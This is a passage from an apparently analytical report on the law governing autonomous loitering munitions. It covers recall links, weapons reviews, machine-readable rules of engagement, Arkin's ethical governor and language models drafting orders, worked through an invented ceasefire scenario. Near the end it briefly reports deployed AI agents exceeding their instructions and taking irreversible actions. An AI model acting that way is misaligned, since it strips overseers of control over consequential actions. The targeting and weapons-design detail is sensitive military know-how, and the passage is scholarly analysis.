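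States disagreed over the phrase "those who plan or decide upon an attack" when they negotiated the Protocol. The Swiss delegation feared that it would burden junior officers with responsibilities that belonged to their superiors, and Jensen records similar statements from Afghanistan, Austria, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most delegations still wanted a single provision for every situation, including close combat, where a junior officer may have to make the decision.

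Responsibility is therefore spread along the chain of command, as it was before autonomous weapons. Jensen retells an example from the scholar Merel Ekelhof, in which an F-16 pilot attacks through bad weather. The pilot can't see the target and gathered none of the intelligence on it. A targeting cell that included a lawyer approved the target, and the pilot relies on the cell's work, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance.

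When facts change after launch, the first person to notice may be someone who neither planned the attack nor decided on it. The cyber experts thought that such people must still take appropriate steps if they learn that a target is protected. On their view, an analyst who sees the civilian column at minute 50 would have to report it. The report helps only if the commander has arranged for it to reach someone who can act on it, and making that arrangement falls under the duty of constant care.

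### Does the law require a data link?

The argument against such a requirement starts from existing practice. Nobody can recall an artillery shell, yet armed forces have used shells for centuries and nobody has concluded that this makes them unlawful. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, whom Jensen quotes, say the same has been true since the first thrown rock and call "the inability to suspend and abort the attack after launch" the essence of a projectile weapon.

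Homing weapons are more relevant because they also help find the target. In *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons*, the retired US Air Force general David Deptula cites thousands of self-guided air-to-air missiles and the Javelin, a fire-and-forget anti-tank missile that Ukraine has used against Russian armour. Since 1980, ships have carried Phalanx, a gun that detects, evaluates and shoots at incoming threats without operator input (Sari 2026, *Target Selection by AWS*).

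One argument is that if these weapons are lawful, the law must judge an attack by what the attacker knew and could reasonably expect at launch. Jensen reads Article 57(2)(b) this way. The attacker must keep checking until launch, and cancel if necessary, but some attacks cannot be stopped after that.

The American law-of-war specialists Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the loop*, accept that the law might prohibit some conceivable autonomous weapons altogether, but argue that others would be unlawful only when someone uses them unlawfully. In a separate reply to Human Rights Watch, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL*, Schmitt (2013) illustrates the distinction with a rifle, which is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can use it to shoot a civilian. Biological weapons, by contrast, are unlawful even against enemy troops. On this approach, a munition without a link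 is more like a rifle, and the missing link matters only to whether a particular attack is lawful.

The US government goes further and denies that human control is valuable in itself. Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's top lawyer, said in 2019 that human control can help to implement the law but should not be "an end in itself". A US paper to the UN talks in 2018 listed ways autonomous functions could reduce the risk to civilians, including mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. A munition with such a mechanism could limit its own effects without a communications link.

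The opposing argument is that a gunner's judgement has to hold only for the minute or so a shell is in flight, and at one place, while a commander who launches a munition that searches for an hour or two has to judge strikes that may happen much later, at places and under conditions nobody has yet seen. The ICRC insists on strict constraints for this reason. The ICRC (2026) also argues that the law already prohibits weapons whose effects the user cannot limit as required.

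William Boothby, a former Royal Air Force lawyer who has written textbooks on weapons law, takes a position between the two. He accepts that planners can take the necessary precautions in advance, but only if the conditions they checked will hold for the whole search, as they might over remote desert or open sea. Elsewhere, someone would have to be able to intervene.

Human Rights Watch argues in *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) that autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants and would be unable to understand subtle signs of human intentions. A data link could send such a weapon the location of a ceasefire line, but it would not help the weapon interpret a frightened man's behaviour unless a person watched the video and made the decision. The organisation wants a treaty that bans some of these weapons and regulates others.

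The wording of Article 57 gives some support to the view that the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues after launch. The proportionality rule in the preceding subparagraph refers to "deciding to launch" an attack, but the cancellation rule doesn't mention launching, and "suspend" fits an attack under way at least as well as one in preparation. However, "it becomes apparent" implies that someone can find out, and the text doesn't specify who.

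The law does not forbid all anti-vehicle mines, even though one may wait for months and usually nobody can recall it. But states have agreed that forces must take particular care to minimise the indiscriminate effects of landmines, record where they lay them as far as possible, and clear them or make them harmless after the fighting. Most states have also banned anti-personnel mines by treaty. This precedent suggests that a weapon can be lawful without a recall channel, but that it needs more limits the longer it remains dangerous.

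Jensen denies that the law requires human judgement in selecting targets, but he also writes that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether on evidence from outside or on evidence they gather themselves. He doesn't explain why this should apply to autonomous weapons when he accepts that missiles cannot be recalled. The best explanation is probably that a weapon that searches for hours has far more opportunities to stop than a missile in its last seconds. If so, he agrees with the ICRC more than his general view would suggest.

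The two camps also differ less in practice than they seem to. Even those who judge an attack at launch agree that a commander must consider what is likely to happen next. If civilians often use a road, the commander must expect them there, and a launch that takes no account of them is unlawful on either view. The camps disagree about changes that nobody could reasonably foresee, and about whether a force must equip itself to respond to them. On what seems to be the better reading, the law requires that the judgement made at launch either remain sound for as long as the weapon can attack or be open to correction. This reading does not require a link as such, since a link is only one means of correction, and short time limits reduce the need for it.

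### A two-minute flight and a two-hour search

Suppose first that the munition from the invented case does not search. An operator launches it at minute 49 towards an air-defence vehicle in the southern half of the square, and it strikes two minutes later. The column of displaced civilians enters the square at minute 50. People walk about 130 metres in two minutes, so a careful check of the surroundings just before launch would still be nearly accurate at impact. Both camps would call the attack lawful without a link if somebody made that check.

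In two hours the same people could walk 8 km, most of the way across the square, so a check of a target's surroundings at launch cannot account for who may be near the target later.

If, purely for illustration, there is a 1% chance in any two minutes that something happens to make an attack in the square unlawful, the risk is 1% over a two-minute flight and 1 − 0.99⁶⁰, or about 45%, over a two-hour search. If the chance over open sea is assumed to be 0.01% in any two minutes, the risk over a two-hour search there is about 0.6%, less than that of the two-minute flight over farmland. Most of these changes would not lead to an unlawful strike, since the munition might never find a vehicle. But the figures support Boothby's view that place matters as well as time, and they suggest that a legal limit set only in minutes would be a poor one.

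For the two-hour search over farmland, the answer depends on what the planners knew. If fighting had already driven families down that road for several days, they should have expected more families to come. Launching without a link, an exclusion zone around the road or a shorter time limit would then probably breach the duty of precaution, whichever side is right about what the law requires after launch.

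If the column came as a complete surprise, the camps disagree. Someone who judges the attack at launch would call a strike beside the column at minute 60 a tragedy but not a violation. The ICRC's reasoning suggests that the commander had already violated the law by releasing a weapon for two hours over inhabited land without being able to foresee or limit its effects. The ICRC's position is more convincing here, because a commander who plans a two-hour search over farmland can certainly predict that people will move, even though they may not be able to predict a particular column.

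If the link works, it matters much less that the column was unexpected. Once staff know about the column, Article 57(2)(b) requires them to stop any strike likely to cause excessive civilian harm, but not to end the whole search. An exclusion zone that moves with the column and includes a generous margin might satisfy the law, and a recall certainly would. The strike in the northern half, where the ceasefire is the only change, raises a different question.

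### Having a link, and choosing a weapon without one

A communications link to the weapon makes it feasible to cancel an attack, so a force that has one must be ready to use it. If an operator with a working abort command learns that the target is a school bus and still has 30 seconds to act, the force can no longer argue in its defence that the munition could not be recalled. This follows directly from Article 57(2)(b).

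It is less certain whether someone must also monitor the attack after launch. The duty to cancel begins when the problem "becomes apparent", and a headquarters that isn't watching will rarely notice it. The duties of constant care and verification prevent a force from using that as an excuse, but they don't require perfect surveillance. One person can reasonably follow the video from a single munition but not from forty. If one person was supervising forty, a court would have to ask whether the force could have assigned more people or launched fewer munitions.

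If a link brings more duties, a force might prefer weapons without one. Article 57(2)(a)(ii) limits this incentive by requiring planners to take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics. Suppose a unit planning a two-hour search over farmland has two munitions with the same range and warhead, but only one can receive a recall message. The unit would find it hard to justify choosing the other for convenience.

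But a commander might have no linked munition within range, or might know that communications in the area are too poor for a link to help. Using a crewed aircraft, shortening the search or waiting for an observer may reduce the risk more than a link would. If none of these is feasible and the judgement made at launch can't remain valid, the commander must not attack the target.

Under the usual view, the law does not oblige a state to buy precision-guided bombs, but a force that has them available may have to use them where they would spare civilians. By the same reasoning, it would be difficult to find a duty to buy data links in Article 57. A poorer army could lawfully own and use munitions without links, but in fewer places than munitions with them.

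In *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the Australian researcher Kate Conroy (2024) notes that most modern weapons leave a gap between the decision and its effect. When autonomous functions operate in that gap, she says, people must understand their parameters and be able to vouch for how the system will behave while nobody can intervene. This condition is demanding even for a munition with a communications link, because the link may fail. The judgement at launch must therefore include what the weapon should do by default if that happens.

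### Breaking the rules of engagement and breaking the law

An attack can violate a force's own rules without violating IHL. Suppose the munition destroys an enemy air-defence vehicle on uninhabited land 3 km from a border, although the ROE prohibit strikes within 5 km of it. The vehicle is a military objective and the strike harms no civilians. The operators have broken their orders, but not the rules on distinction, proportionality or precaution, though the strike may have serious diplomatic consequences.

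Now suppose the ROE permit attacks on these vehicles throughout the square. At minute 60 an operator sees the column surround one of them and judges that a strike would kill dozens of people for a small military gain. The link works, but he lets the munition continue. He has broken Article 57(2)(b) even though the ROE permitted the attack.

The strike in the north after the ceasefire falls between these examples. If headquarters ordered its forces to stop firing there, the strike breaks the ROE. It also breaches the agreement with the other side and could restart the fighting. But the vehicle is still military equipment, and Article 57(2)(b) does not list a ceasefire as a reason to cancel an attack. Article 52 requires that destroying a target offer a "definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time, and a lawyer could argue that destroying the vehicle no longer does. That argument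 is stronger for a lasting peace than for a pause of a few days, during which the enemy might repair or move its air defences.

The law forbids agreeing to a ceasefire with the intention of surprising an enemy who relies on it. A commander could expect to be accused of this if they knew a ceasefire would start at minute 50 and, at minute 45, launched a munition that could operate for two hours and that they had no way to stop.

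Friendly fire shows the same gap between the two sets of rules. The Protocol defines attacks as violence "against the adversary", and Article 57 protects civilians, so these provisions did little to protect the Tornado's crew in 2003. Updates about the positions of friendly forces are therefore far more useful for following the ROE and the commander's intent than for complying with IHL. A feed limited to what IHL requires would omit some of the messages commanders care about most.

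Breaches of the ROE and of IHL also have different consequences. A force's own disciplinary system usually handles breaches of the ROE. In the United States, such a breach also conflicts with Directive 3000.09, which requires people who authorise or operate autonomous weapons to follow the applicable ROE. A breach of IHL makes the state responsible and obliges it to make full reparation. Individuals may face prosecution for war crimes, but most such crimes require intent, which prosecutors may struggle to prove when software selected the target. Jensen cites the law professor Laura Dickinson, who argues that administrative inquiries and sanctions could fill part of this gap because they can lead to organisational reforms as well as individual penalties.

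### What a weapons review must ask

Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". States that have not joined the treaty may not have this duty, since it is disputed whether the duty is part of customary law, but the United States reviews its weapons under its own directives. Conroy considers stronger reviews the easiest improvement to achieve. Jensen concedes that states do not always strictly observe the review requirement.

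An ordinary shell will behave in much the same way for decades after its legal review. If a munition's behaviour depends on messages it receives later, reviewers must first find out what those messages can change. Moving a boundary on the munition's map keeps its behaviour within the range they tested. Sending it a new target profile, so that a weapon approved for use against radar vehicles begins to attack lorries, comes close to creating a different weapon. Reviewers should specify in advance which updates operators may send freely and which need another review. Jensen expects follow-up reviews for weapons that change or learn on the battlefield.

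They also have to examine the weapon without any updates. If an attack would be lawful only with current information, the approval must state that condition, and commanders must receive it in a form they can use. For example, the approval could read "lawful over inhabited land with a working link, but only at sea without one." An approval without such conditions would leave the unit to discover the limits for itself. If lawful use depends on the ability to stop an attack, reviewers need evidence that a stop message works, even late in the weapon's approach. Jensen treats this as at least partly a design requirement, which reviewers should test.

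A weapon may have functions that are switched off. The ICRC's *Loitering munitions* (2023), an article on its law and policy blog, discusses the Kargu-2, a Turkish munition that, according to a UN report, attacked militias in Libya in 2020 without human supervision. The manufacturer disputed this and said an operator had carried out the attack, although its earlier advertising had mentioned both autonomous and manual modes. The article concludes that some loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to strike on sensor data without human assessment. Whatever happened in Libya, if an operator or a software update could enable the autonomous mode, a review that covered only the manual mode would miss the most important legal question about the weapon.

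The ICRC warns that a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature if machine learning can change how it functions after activation and its user cannot understand or predict the result. Such a weapon might be unlawful everywhere, whatever limits a commander set. An update from headquarters is different in principle, because a person chose it and others can test it first. But if the update replaces the recognition software with a newly trained version an hour before launch, the unit may understand the munition's behaviour no better than if the munition had learned by itself. Reviewers would therefore have to ask how much testing each new version receives and who has the authority to block an untested one.

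## Can rules of engagement and commander's intent be written so that a machine can apply them?

It is easy to write a test that a computer can run for an order to stay south of a line, but hard to write one for an order to respect the spirit of a ceasefire. Most rules of engagement fall between the two, and the real ones are usually classified. The best public substitute is the *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew et al., 2009), written by a team of serving and retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States. It offers a long menu of numbered rules that any country can adapt for training or operations.

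### Rules that become checks

Many of the handbook's rules have blanks marked "SPECIFY", which drafters fill with an area, a distance, a type of weapon or a nationality. Rule 30A, for instance, permits attacks on declared hostile forces and other military objectives within a specified area. If drafters define the area with map coordinates, a computer can test whether a position lies inside it.

| Rule | What it does | What a computer would need |
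|---|---|---|
| 30A | Permits attacks on declared hostile forces within an area | A boundary, and a way to recognise those forces |
| 30C | Prohibits attacks on specified property | A list of positions |
| 31C | Requires a set number or combination of means of identification | A count of the means that agree |
| 31D | Prohibits identifying targets with information from specified sources | A label on each report showing where it came from |
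| 50B | Prohibits going closer than a set distance to an area | A map and its own position |
| 57E | Permits force against units that enter a zone and don't leave when warned | A boundary, a way to warn them, and evidence that they understood |
| 10C | Permits deadly force in individual self-defence | A judgement about whether an attack is imminent |

Several of the handbook's conventions suit software well. Commanders must assume they have no authority for any action the ROE do not mention, except in self-defence. Programmers call this "deny by default". Some rules apply only after a named commander activates them, perhaps for one area or a limited time, so software can treat them as switches with conditions. Commanders may tighten the ROE they receive but not loosen them, so a computer that holds orders from several headquarters can combine them by permitting only what all of them permit.

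Even a rule that is easy to encode can fail to serve its purpose once encoded. Rule 31C lets drafters require, for example, two means of identification, and its list includes the behaviour of a track, information from a data link and "other means requiring a response". In 2003 the Patriot crews who shot down the American F/A-18 had a track that looked like a missile and a matching report from a second battery. A program that only counted the means of identification would have treated the requirement as met. The drafters presumably wanted independent confirmation, which is much harder for a program to check than the number of means.

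### Terms that need judgement

Cole and colleagues define hostile intent as the threat of an imminent use of force, which requires both a capability and an intention. They give seven examples of behaviour that may reveal it, such as aiming weapons, adopting an attack profile, coming within weapon range or failing to respond to queries and warnings. A sensor could register most of these, but the handbook warns that "there is no checklist of indicators that will conclusively determine hostile intent". The British Tornado had no hostile intent, yet it would have met two of the indicators because it descended like a missile and did not answer the battery's query.

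A munition can avoid this problem more easily than an air-defence battery can. Hostile intent matters mainly for self-defence, and a munition that destroys itself when it strikes has little need to defend itself. Its ROE can depend on what the target is, such as a particular type of vehicle belonging to a declared enemy, whatever the vehicle is doing, while a battery has to decide whether an approaching object is attacking it. Drafters of the munition's ROE would still have to narrow rule 30A, because its definition of hostile forces can include civilians who take a direct part in the fighting. Those civilians are lawful targets only because of what they are doing, so including them would require the judgement about behaviour that the drafters were trying to avoid.

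The handbook also has an 11-step model checklist for planned attacks. Software could answer three of the steps largely by lookup: whether the ROE or orders authorise the attack, whether the target is on a no-strike or restricted list, and whether the ROE permit collateral damage. It could also help estimate whether civilians are likely to be harmed and whether another target offers the same advantage at less risk.

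Other steps require judging whether the target contributes effectively to the enemy's military action, whether destroying it now would bring a definite military advantage, whether the attacker has taken all feasible precautions, and whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. These judgments depend on the rest of the campaign, and deciding whether harm is "excessive" means comparing it with military advantage, though the two have no common unit. The last step permits the attack but requires the attacker to keep monitoring and to reassess if circumstances change, so the checklist is meant to be a loop.

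Commanders can sometimes replace a rule that requires judgement with a stricter one that requires less. Cole and colleagues suggest, for example, prohibiting any attack that would foreseeably cause collateral damage, or any attack expected to harm children or a specified number of people. Under the first prohibition, a munition would only have to detect that civilians might be close, rather than weigh their lives against the value of destroying an enemy vehicle. Planners could help by excluding every area near a building, since a sensor may miss people indoors.

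Under this rule, the munition will leave alone some vehicles that the law would allow it to attack, and an enemy who learns of the rule can park beside houses to avoid attack. That seems acceptable for a munition hunting vehicles over farmland, but it may not be for a battery under missile attack. A numerical limit above zero is a weaker substitute, because someone still has to judge the attacks that fall under the limit. Killing three civilians to destroy an unimportant lorry may well be excessive even if the limit is five.

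### Arkin's ethical governor

The best-known attempt to put such checks inside a weapon is the "ethical governor", a prototype that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built with US Army funding. They took the name from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps its speed within safe limits. Arkin's version sits between the software that proposes an attack and the parts of the robot that would carry it out, and works roughly as follows:

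1. The control software proposes an attack.
2. An evidence module converts sensor readings, map data and mission information into statements that are either true or false, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a medical facility".
3. The governor retrieves the active constraints. Those that encode the law of war sit in a long-term store, which nobody can change without a special two-key permission. Those that encode the ROE sit in a short-term store, which planners fill for each mission.
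4. It tests the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the attack.
5. If none applies, it looks for an obligation, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. If it finds none, it blocks the attack.
6. It then compares ways of carrying out the attack, estimates the harm from each, and blocks the attack if even the least harmful option exceeds the level allowed for that target.
7. If it blocks the attack, it reports which constraint was responsible, so that the robot or its commander can change the plan.

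Written as logic, the test is

attack permitted = D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ F₂ ∨ … ) ∧ (O₁ ∨ O₂ ∨ … ) ∧ H

where D means the software has identified the target with enough certainty, each F is a prohibition that applies, each O is an obligation that applies, and H means the expected harm is acceptable. The formula is simple, and Arkin regards that as a virtue. He told Robohub that the logic "doesn't have to be deep" because the rules are so explicit in many cases.

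His group tested the governor on a simulated drone. In one scenario the drone found enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, inside a zone where it was authorised to attack. The control software proposed an attack and the governor blocked it, because the group had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark. In the other scenario, an enemy convoy had stopped between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected every option that would have damaged either building and approved one that might kill the people in the taxi.

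These simulations showed that the logic worked when the statements fed into it were true, but not that a real drone could produce true statements. The group assumed that accurate identification would eventually be possible, and the simulation supplied it. In the past cases, the usual failure was in identification. A governor over Kunduz that received the statement "the target is the compound the Afghans described" would not have blocked the strike unless it also had the no-strike list and the building's correct position.

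In the taxi scenario, the prototype decided what counted as "excessive" using a table with five levels of military necessity and four levels of collateral damage, which marked each of the 20 combinations as permissible or forbidden. The group called the values purely hypothetical. Whoever filled in the table made the moral judgement before anyone knew about this convoy or this taxi. That might be acceptable if a commander had filled it in for one short mission, but it is much harder to defend as a general account of proportionality.

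In the cemetery scenario, the written description of the constraint forbids attacks on cultural property, but its logical form forbids attacks on any target near cultural property. The logical form is stricter, which is the safer way to err, but a lawyer's approval of the English text would not cover the rule the drone followed. A review has to cover the logical form, and probably needs a lawyer and a programmer to read it together.

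The governor also permits an attack only if there is an obligation to carry it out, while the Sanremo rules only permit or forbid actions. Cole and colleagues say that ROE do not assign missions or tasks, which come in operations orders. A munition therefore needs both the ROE and the operations order in a form it can use.

It is unclear what became of the idea in the Pentagon. Arkin told the journalist Paul Hyman that researchers finish a project, hand it in and "get little or no feedback". His group later adapted the governor for health care.

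### Golden Horde and its preloaded rules

The US Air Force tried a form of constraint checking on real bombs in December 2020. In a programme called Golden Horde, an F-16 released two Small Diameter Bombs modified to communicate with each other. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL demonstrates first-ever collaborative weapon technologies*, the bombs made contact and detected a GPS jammer. They then checked "pre-defined Rules of Engagement", which a mission planner had loaded before the flight, determined that the jammer did not have the highest priority, and together identified the two targets that did.

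Both bombs missed those targets and struck a fail-safe location because an improper software load kept the new guidance commands from reaching the navigation system.

Janes (2021) reported that the system selects only from set plays and "cannot violate defined Rules of Engagement". According to Task & Purpose, the plays are approved group behaviours that planners load in a "Playbook" before the mission. The laboratory's account supports the claim about plays, but the test does little to support "cannot". The software that applied the rules seems to have worked, but where the bombs landed still depended on another component, which had not received its commands. Nothing suggests that hitting the fail-safe location broke a rule. In a war, though, a fallback aim point would need the same checks and updates as any other target, because a shelter might have opened beside it after the planner chose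 it.

The laboratory also used "rules of engagement" in a narrow sense. The only rule whose effect it described ranked targets by importance, and under the Sanremo handbook that ranking would go in an operations order. The laboratory called the bombs semi-autonomous because they followed preset rules and approved plays, but under Directive 3000.09 that label depends on whether an operator selected the targets, regardless of how many rules the weapon follows.

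The laboratory said at the time that it did not intend to move the technology into this bomb, but hoped to build it into other weapons. Further tests followed in 2021. In the last, on 25 May, two F-16s released six bombs, and a ground station sent them a new high-priority target in flight, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *AFRL completes Golden Horde Collaborative Small Diameter Bomb flight demonstrations* (2021). The laboratory said the test had met all three of its objectives, and it moved the work into a new phase called the Colosseum, which combined digital engineering with trials on surrogate drones. The May test showed that a bomb in flight could act on an update, but that update added a target, and none of the three objectives involved an order to leave a target alone.

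### Orders in machine-readable form

Armies have been working on machine-readable orders since about 2000, because staff wanted to send orders from a headquarters' computers to a battle simulation without retyping them. The result was Battle Management Language (BML), a language with a fixed grammar and vocabulary. In 2020 the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization published BML's successor, C2SIM, a standard for exchanging orders and reports among command systems, simulations and robotic vehicles.

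A BML task answers the questions an officer would ask about any order:

| Field | Entry for the hypothetical munition |
|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Joint headquarters |
| Who carries it out | Munition 1 |
| What to do | Search and destroy |
| Whom or what it affects | Air-defence vehicles of one type |
| Where | The 10 km square |
| When | From launch until minute 120 |
| Why | To enable the flight of friendly aircraft later that day |

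The "why" field is the most interesting one here because it can point to another task. If the munition's task is to enable a particular flight, and someone cancels or reroutes that flight, software can find and suspend every task that depended on it. That would deal with the loss of a mission's purpose, which is one of the changes that no onboard sensor can detect. It works only if planners recorded the connection and someone enters the cancellation in the same system. Neither is safe to assume after Minab, where an analyst's note sat in a system that the targeting database could not reach.

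Michael Hieb and Ulrich Schade, who developed a formal grammar for BML, also gave commander's intent its own place, with an expanded purpose, key tasks and a desired end state. A computer can therefore store intent and pass it on in a consistent form, but it may not be able to apply it. For example, a munition's software can transmit the end state "the area is safe for friendly aircraft" without being able to work out whether destroying one damaged vehicle at the edge of the square would help achieve it.

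A much newer proposal, *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), would attach the rules to the machine itself. It calls on governments to register AI agents, defined broadly enough to include autonomous weapons. Each agent would be tied to a responsible legal person and to a digital legal instrument that software evaluates whenever the agent acts. The instrument could bring in the law as it stands at that moment, rather than a copy made when the agent was switched on. A munition would then check the current ROE just before each strike, which would require a connection at that point. Without one, it would have to fall back on the last version received.

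The proposal separates deterministic clauses, which software can settle by a fixed procedure, from semantic evaluation, which requires interpreting meaning. The Sanremo rules can be divided in much the same way. The architecture is still largely untested, and Blycha and colleagues list its threat model and empirical validation among the open questions.

### Language models as interpreters

Commanders don't speak in BML, but a large language model could translate their spoken or written instructions into the fields of an order. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* says that in 2026 the Pentagon launched a $100 million prize challenge for "voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarming technology", and that SpaceX and Anthropic both reportedly made pitches.

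Suppose the commander says, "Search the square until four, only hit the air-defence vehicles, and keep well away from the village." A cautious system would transcribe the speech and use the language model to fill in the fields. Ordinary software would then check that no field is empty, that the village is on the map and that the task stays within the ROE. The system would show the result on a map for the commander to approve or correct.

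"Well away" is the phrase most likely to cause an error, because it gives no distance. The model can either prompt the commander for one or fill in a plausible figure. If it enters 300 m when the commander meant 2 km, the order will still be complete, internally consistent and within the ROE, so it will pass the software check. Nobody will catch the mistake unless the commander looks closely at the circle on the map.

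A demonstration doesn't show how often this happens. That requires measuring the share of complete orders with at least one wrong field, because small error rates add up across fields. If a model gets each of ten fields right 99% of the time (an invented figure), and the errors are independent, about 90% of orders (0.99¹⁰) would be fully correct and roughly one in ten would contain a mistake. If reviewers caught nine out of ten of those, about one order in a hundred would go out wrong. At the pace of the Iran campaign's first day, with more than 1,000 targets, that would be around ten bad orders a day, and reviewers working that fast would probably catch fewer than nine in ten.

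Some errors are also more serious than others. A start time that is five minutes late may mean a missed opportunity, but a missing exclusion zone may get people killed, and it is harder to notice because nothing on the map looks wrong. A useful test would count omitted restrictions separately and include vague, contradictory and interrupted orders as well as clear, complete ones.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that frontier AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". His statement is compatible with using a model to draft orders, as long as a person really checks the drafts. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which deployed AI agents exceeded their instructions and took irreversible actions. These incidents are a good reason to pass a model's output through a simple checker that the model can't alter.

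A model that translates orders can cause harm even if it is kept out of the munition. Transformer describes drones of a kind already used in Ukraine, in which a small vision model on a cheap onboard computer determines whether something is a target while everything else happens in the cloud. A mistranslated order would reach such a drone as an ordinary set of coordinates and times, and the drone would follow it just as it would a correct one.

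### A worked example: the ceasefire as an update

Here are the ROE for the hypothetical munition, written as a record, followed by the version that headquarters issues when it learns of the ceasefire. Times are in minutes after launch, and distances are measured north from the southern edge of the square.

| Field | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing authority | Joint headquarters | Joint headquarters |
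| Issued | 30 minutes before launch | Minute 45 |
| Amends | Nothing | Version 1 |
| Area | The whole square | The whole square until minute 50, then only below the 4.5 km line |
| Period for attacks | Minutes 0 to 120 | Up to minute 120 |
| Target type | One type of air-defence vehicle | The same |
| Exclusions | 500 m around a clinic | The same |
| Expiry | Minute 120 | Minute 120 |

The ceasefire line runs across the middle of the square at 5 km. Headquarters has drawn its own line 500 m further south to allow for blast, fragments and errors in the munition's estimate of its position. In this example, the munition's permission expires when the attack period ends, but a commander who wanted to reconsider the mission halfway through could set the expiry at minute 60. The munition would then lose its permission unless headquarters renewed it.

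At minute 55 the munition finds a vehicle of the right type at 7 km. Under version 1 the vehicle passes every test, because it is also inside the area, within the period and far from the clinic. Under version 2 it is outside the area, so the munition flies on. If the munition had instead found the vehicle at minute 49 and needed two minutes to reach it, a check of the current time would have permitted the attack. The strike would then have landed one minute into the ceasefire, so the check has to use the expected time of impact.

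The civilian column enters the southern half at minute 50, and a local unit sees it. The unit still has version 1 of the ROE. It adds a 2 km exclusion around the column to that copy and, at minute 52, sends out the result, which it also calls version 2.

If the munition always follows the newest message, it will protect the column but stop applying the ceasefire. The north will be open to attack again, because the unit's record covers the whole square. Armed forces could easily make this mistake by following good practice. Cole and colleagues recommend that each ROE message list every rule in force, so that commanders need to keep only the latest one. That works for people, who would probably ask why the ceasefire had vanished, but it is dangerous for a program that replaces one record with another.

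The handbook's sample messages show how easily mistakes get in. In the sample authorisation, the opening paragraph authorises rule 20C, but the list of new rules below it authorises 20D. The next sample is meant to be a different type of message, one that puts authorised rules into effect, but its subject line repeats the authorisation's type and serial number. An officer would work out within seconds what the sender meant, but a program that filed messages by type and number might discard the second message as a duplicate.

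A few fixed rules would resolve the conflict over the square, provided the messages are genuine and arrive in time. Any authorised unit may add an exclusion, but only the issuing headquarters or a higher one may widen what the munition can attack. Every update must name the version it amends and carry a number that only headquarters can assign. If an update amends a version that the munition no longer holds, the munition adds the update's exclusions, ignores the rest and reports the conflict. Here it would keep the ceasefire line and stay 2 km away from the column. Headquarters would then issue version 3, combining the two.

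These rules err on the side of not attacking. Exclusions would accumulate, and one entered by mistake would stay in force until headquarters removed it, so the commander would lose some targets.

Expiry needs similar care, because the munition may attack less when a permission lapses but more when an exclusion does. In 20 minutes people walking at 4 km an hour cover about 1.3 km, so the 2 km zone around the column would still leave a margin of about 700 m at minute 72. After that, the unit's report is too old to rely on. Letting the exclusion expire at that point would be a serious error, because it would reopen the ground around the column to attack. It would be better for the permission to attack anywhere in the south to lapse unless someone sends a new position for the column.

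The record still leaves things out. It represents "excessive" only as a fixed distance from people. Nothing in it distinguishes a crew that is surrendering from one that is changing a tyre. If an air-defence vehicle in the north broke the ceasefire and fired at a friendly aircraft, version 2 would still prohibit the munition from attacking the vehicle, and only a new version from headquarters could change that.

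The most troubling gap is that a vehicle can pass every test even though destroying it could end the ceasefire. Suppose the terms require the enemy to withdraw its air defences from the northern half, and the only usable road runs south. At minute 65 a vehicle crosses the 4.5 km line, several kilometres from the column and the clinic. It is the right type, in the permitted area, at a permitted time, but its crew are there because they are complying with the agreement.

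### Intent and the unforeseen

That vehicle illustrates the main objection to this approach. Commander's intent is meant for events that the drafters of the rules did not foresee, and a list of constraints, however long, covers only what somebody thought of. If drafters could list every case in which the rules should yield to the purpose, nobody would need a separate statement of purpose. On this view, a machine could follow a perfect translation of the ROE and still attack the withdrawing vehicle, because it would not understand the commander's purpose.

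Defenders of constraints can answer that narrow missions require very little interpretation of intent. A Marine platoon with a week-long mission in a town has to interpret its commander's purpose every day and sometimes act on its own initiative, whereas a munition that may attack one type of ship in an empty stretch of sea for 20 minutes will hardly ever have to. The munition also only has to recognise when an attack would no longer serve the commander's purpose, and then hold back. Unlike the Marines, it isn't meant to find new ways of achieving that purpose.

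Cherry and Johnson's comparison of an autonomous system with a Marine platoon supports this answer for the choice of method. It fits less well when the goal itself has become doubtful, which is when intent matters most.

The reply works for the short mission at sea but not for two hours over farmland. An instruction to hold back when something unexpected happens makes sense only if the machine can detect the unexpected event. A vehicle withdrawing under a ceasefire looks like any other vehicle on a road, so nothing would trigger the munition's software to hold back.

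An onboard language model given the commander's intent in plain words would still need the data link to learn the terms of a ceasefire. Once it had them, it might reason that attacking a withdrawing enemy defeats the ceasefire's purpose. But if headquarters can send the terms, it can also send an exclusion along the withdrawal route, which is shorter, easier to test and needs no interpretation by the weapon.

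Headquarters may not realise that the exclusion is needed. The officers who receive the ceasefire terms may not know that a munition is searching over that road, and the munition's operators may not have read the terms. A language model may be better suited to finding such conflicts at headquarters than to flying on the munition. It could compare each new agreement or report with the ROE records in force and alert an officer to possible conflicts. A false alarm would take a few minutes of the officer's time, and a missed conflict would leave the force no worse off than without the model, as long as the staff kept checking for themselves.

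## How does new information reach a weapon in operation, and how soon is it out of date?

An exclusion zone protects people only after the munition has received and applied it. In the ceasefire example, the local unit sent the munition an update two minutes after seeing the civilian column. Many forces would not give a local unit that authority, so suppose instead that the unit reports to headquarters, which sends the update. The times below are invented.

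| Step | Done by minute | What can delay it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation: the unit sees the column | 50 | Nobody is looking at the road | Wrong position or wrong count |
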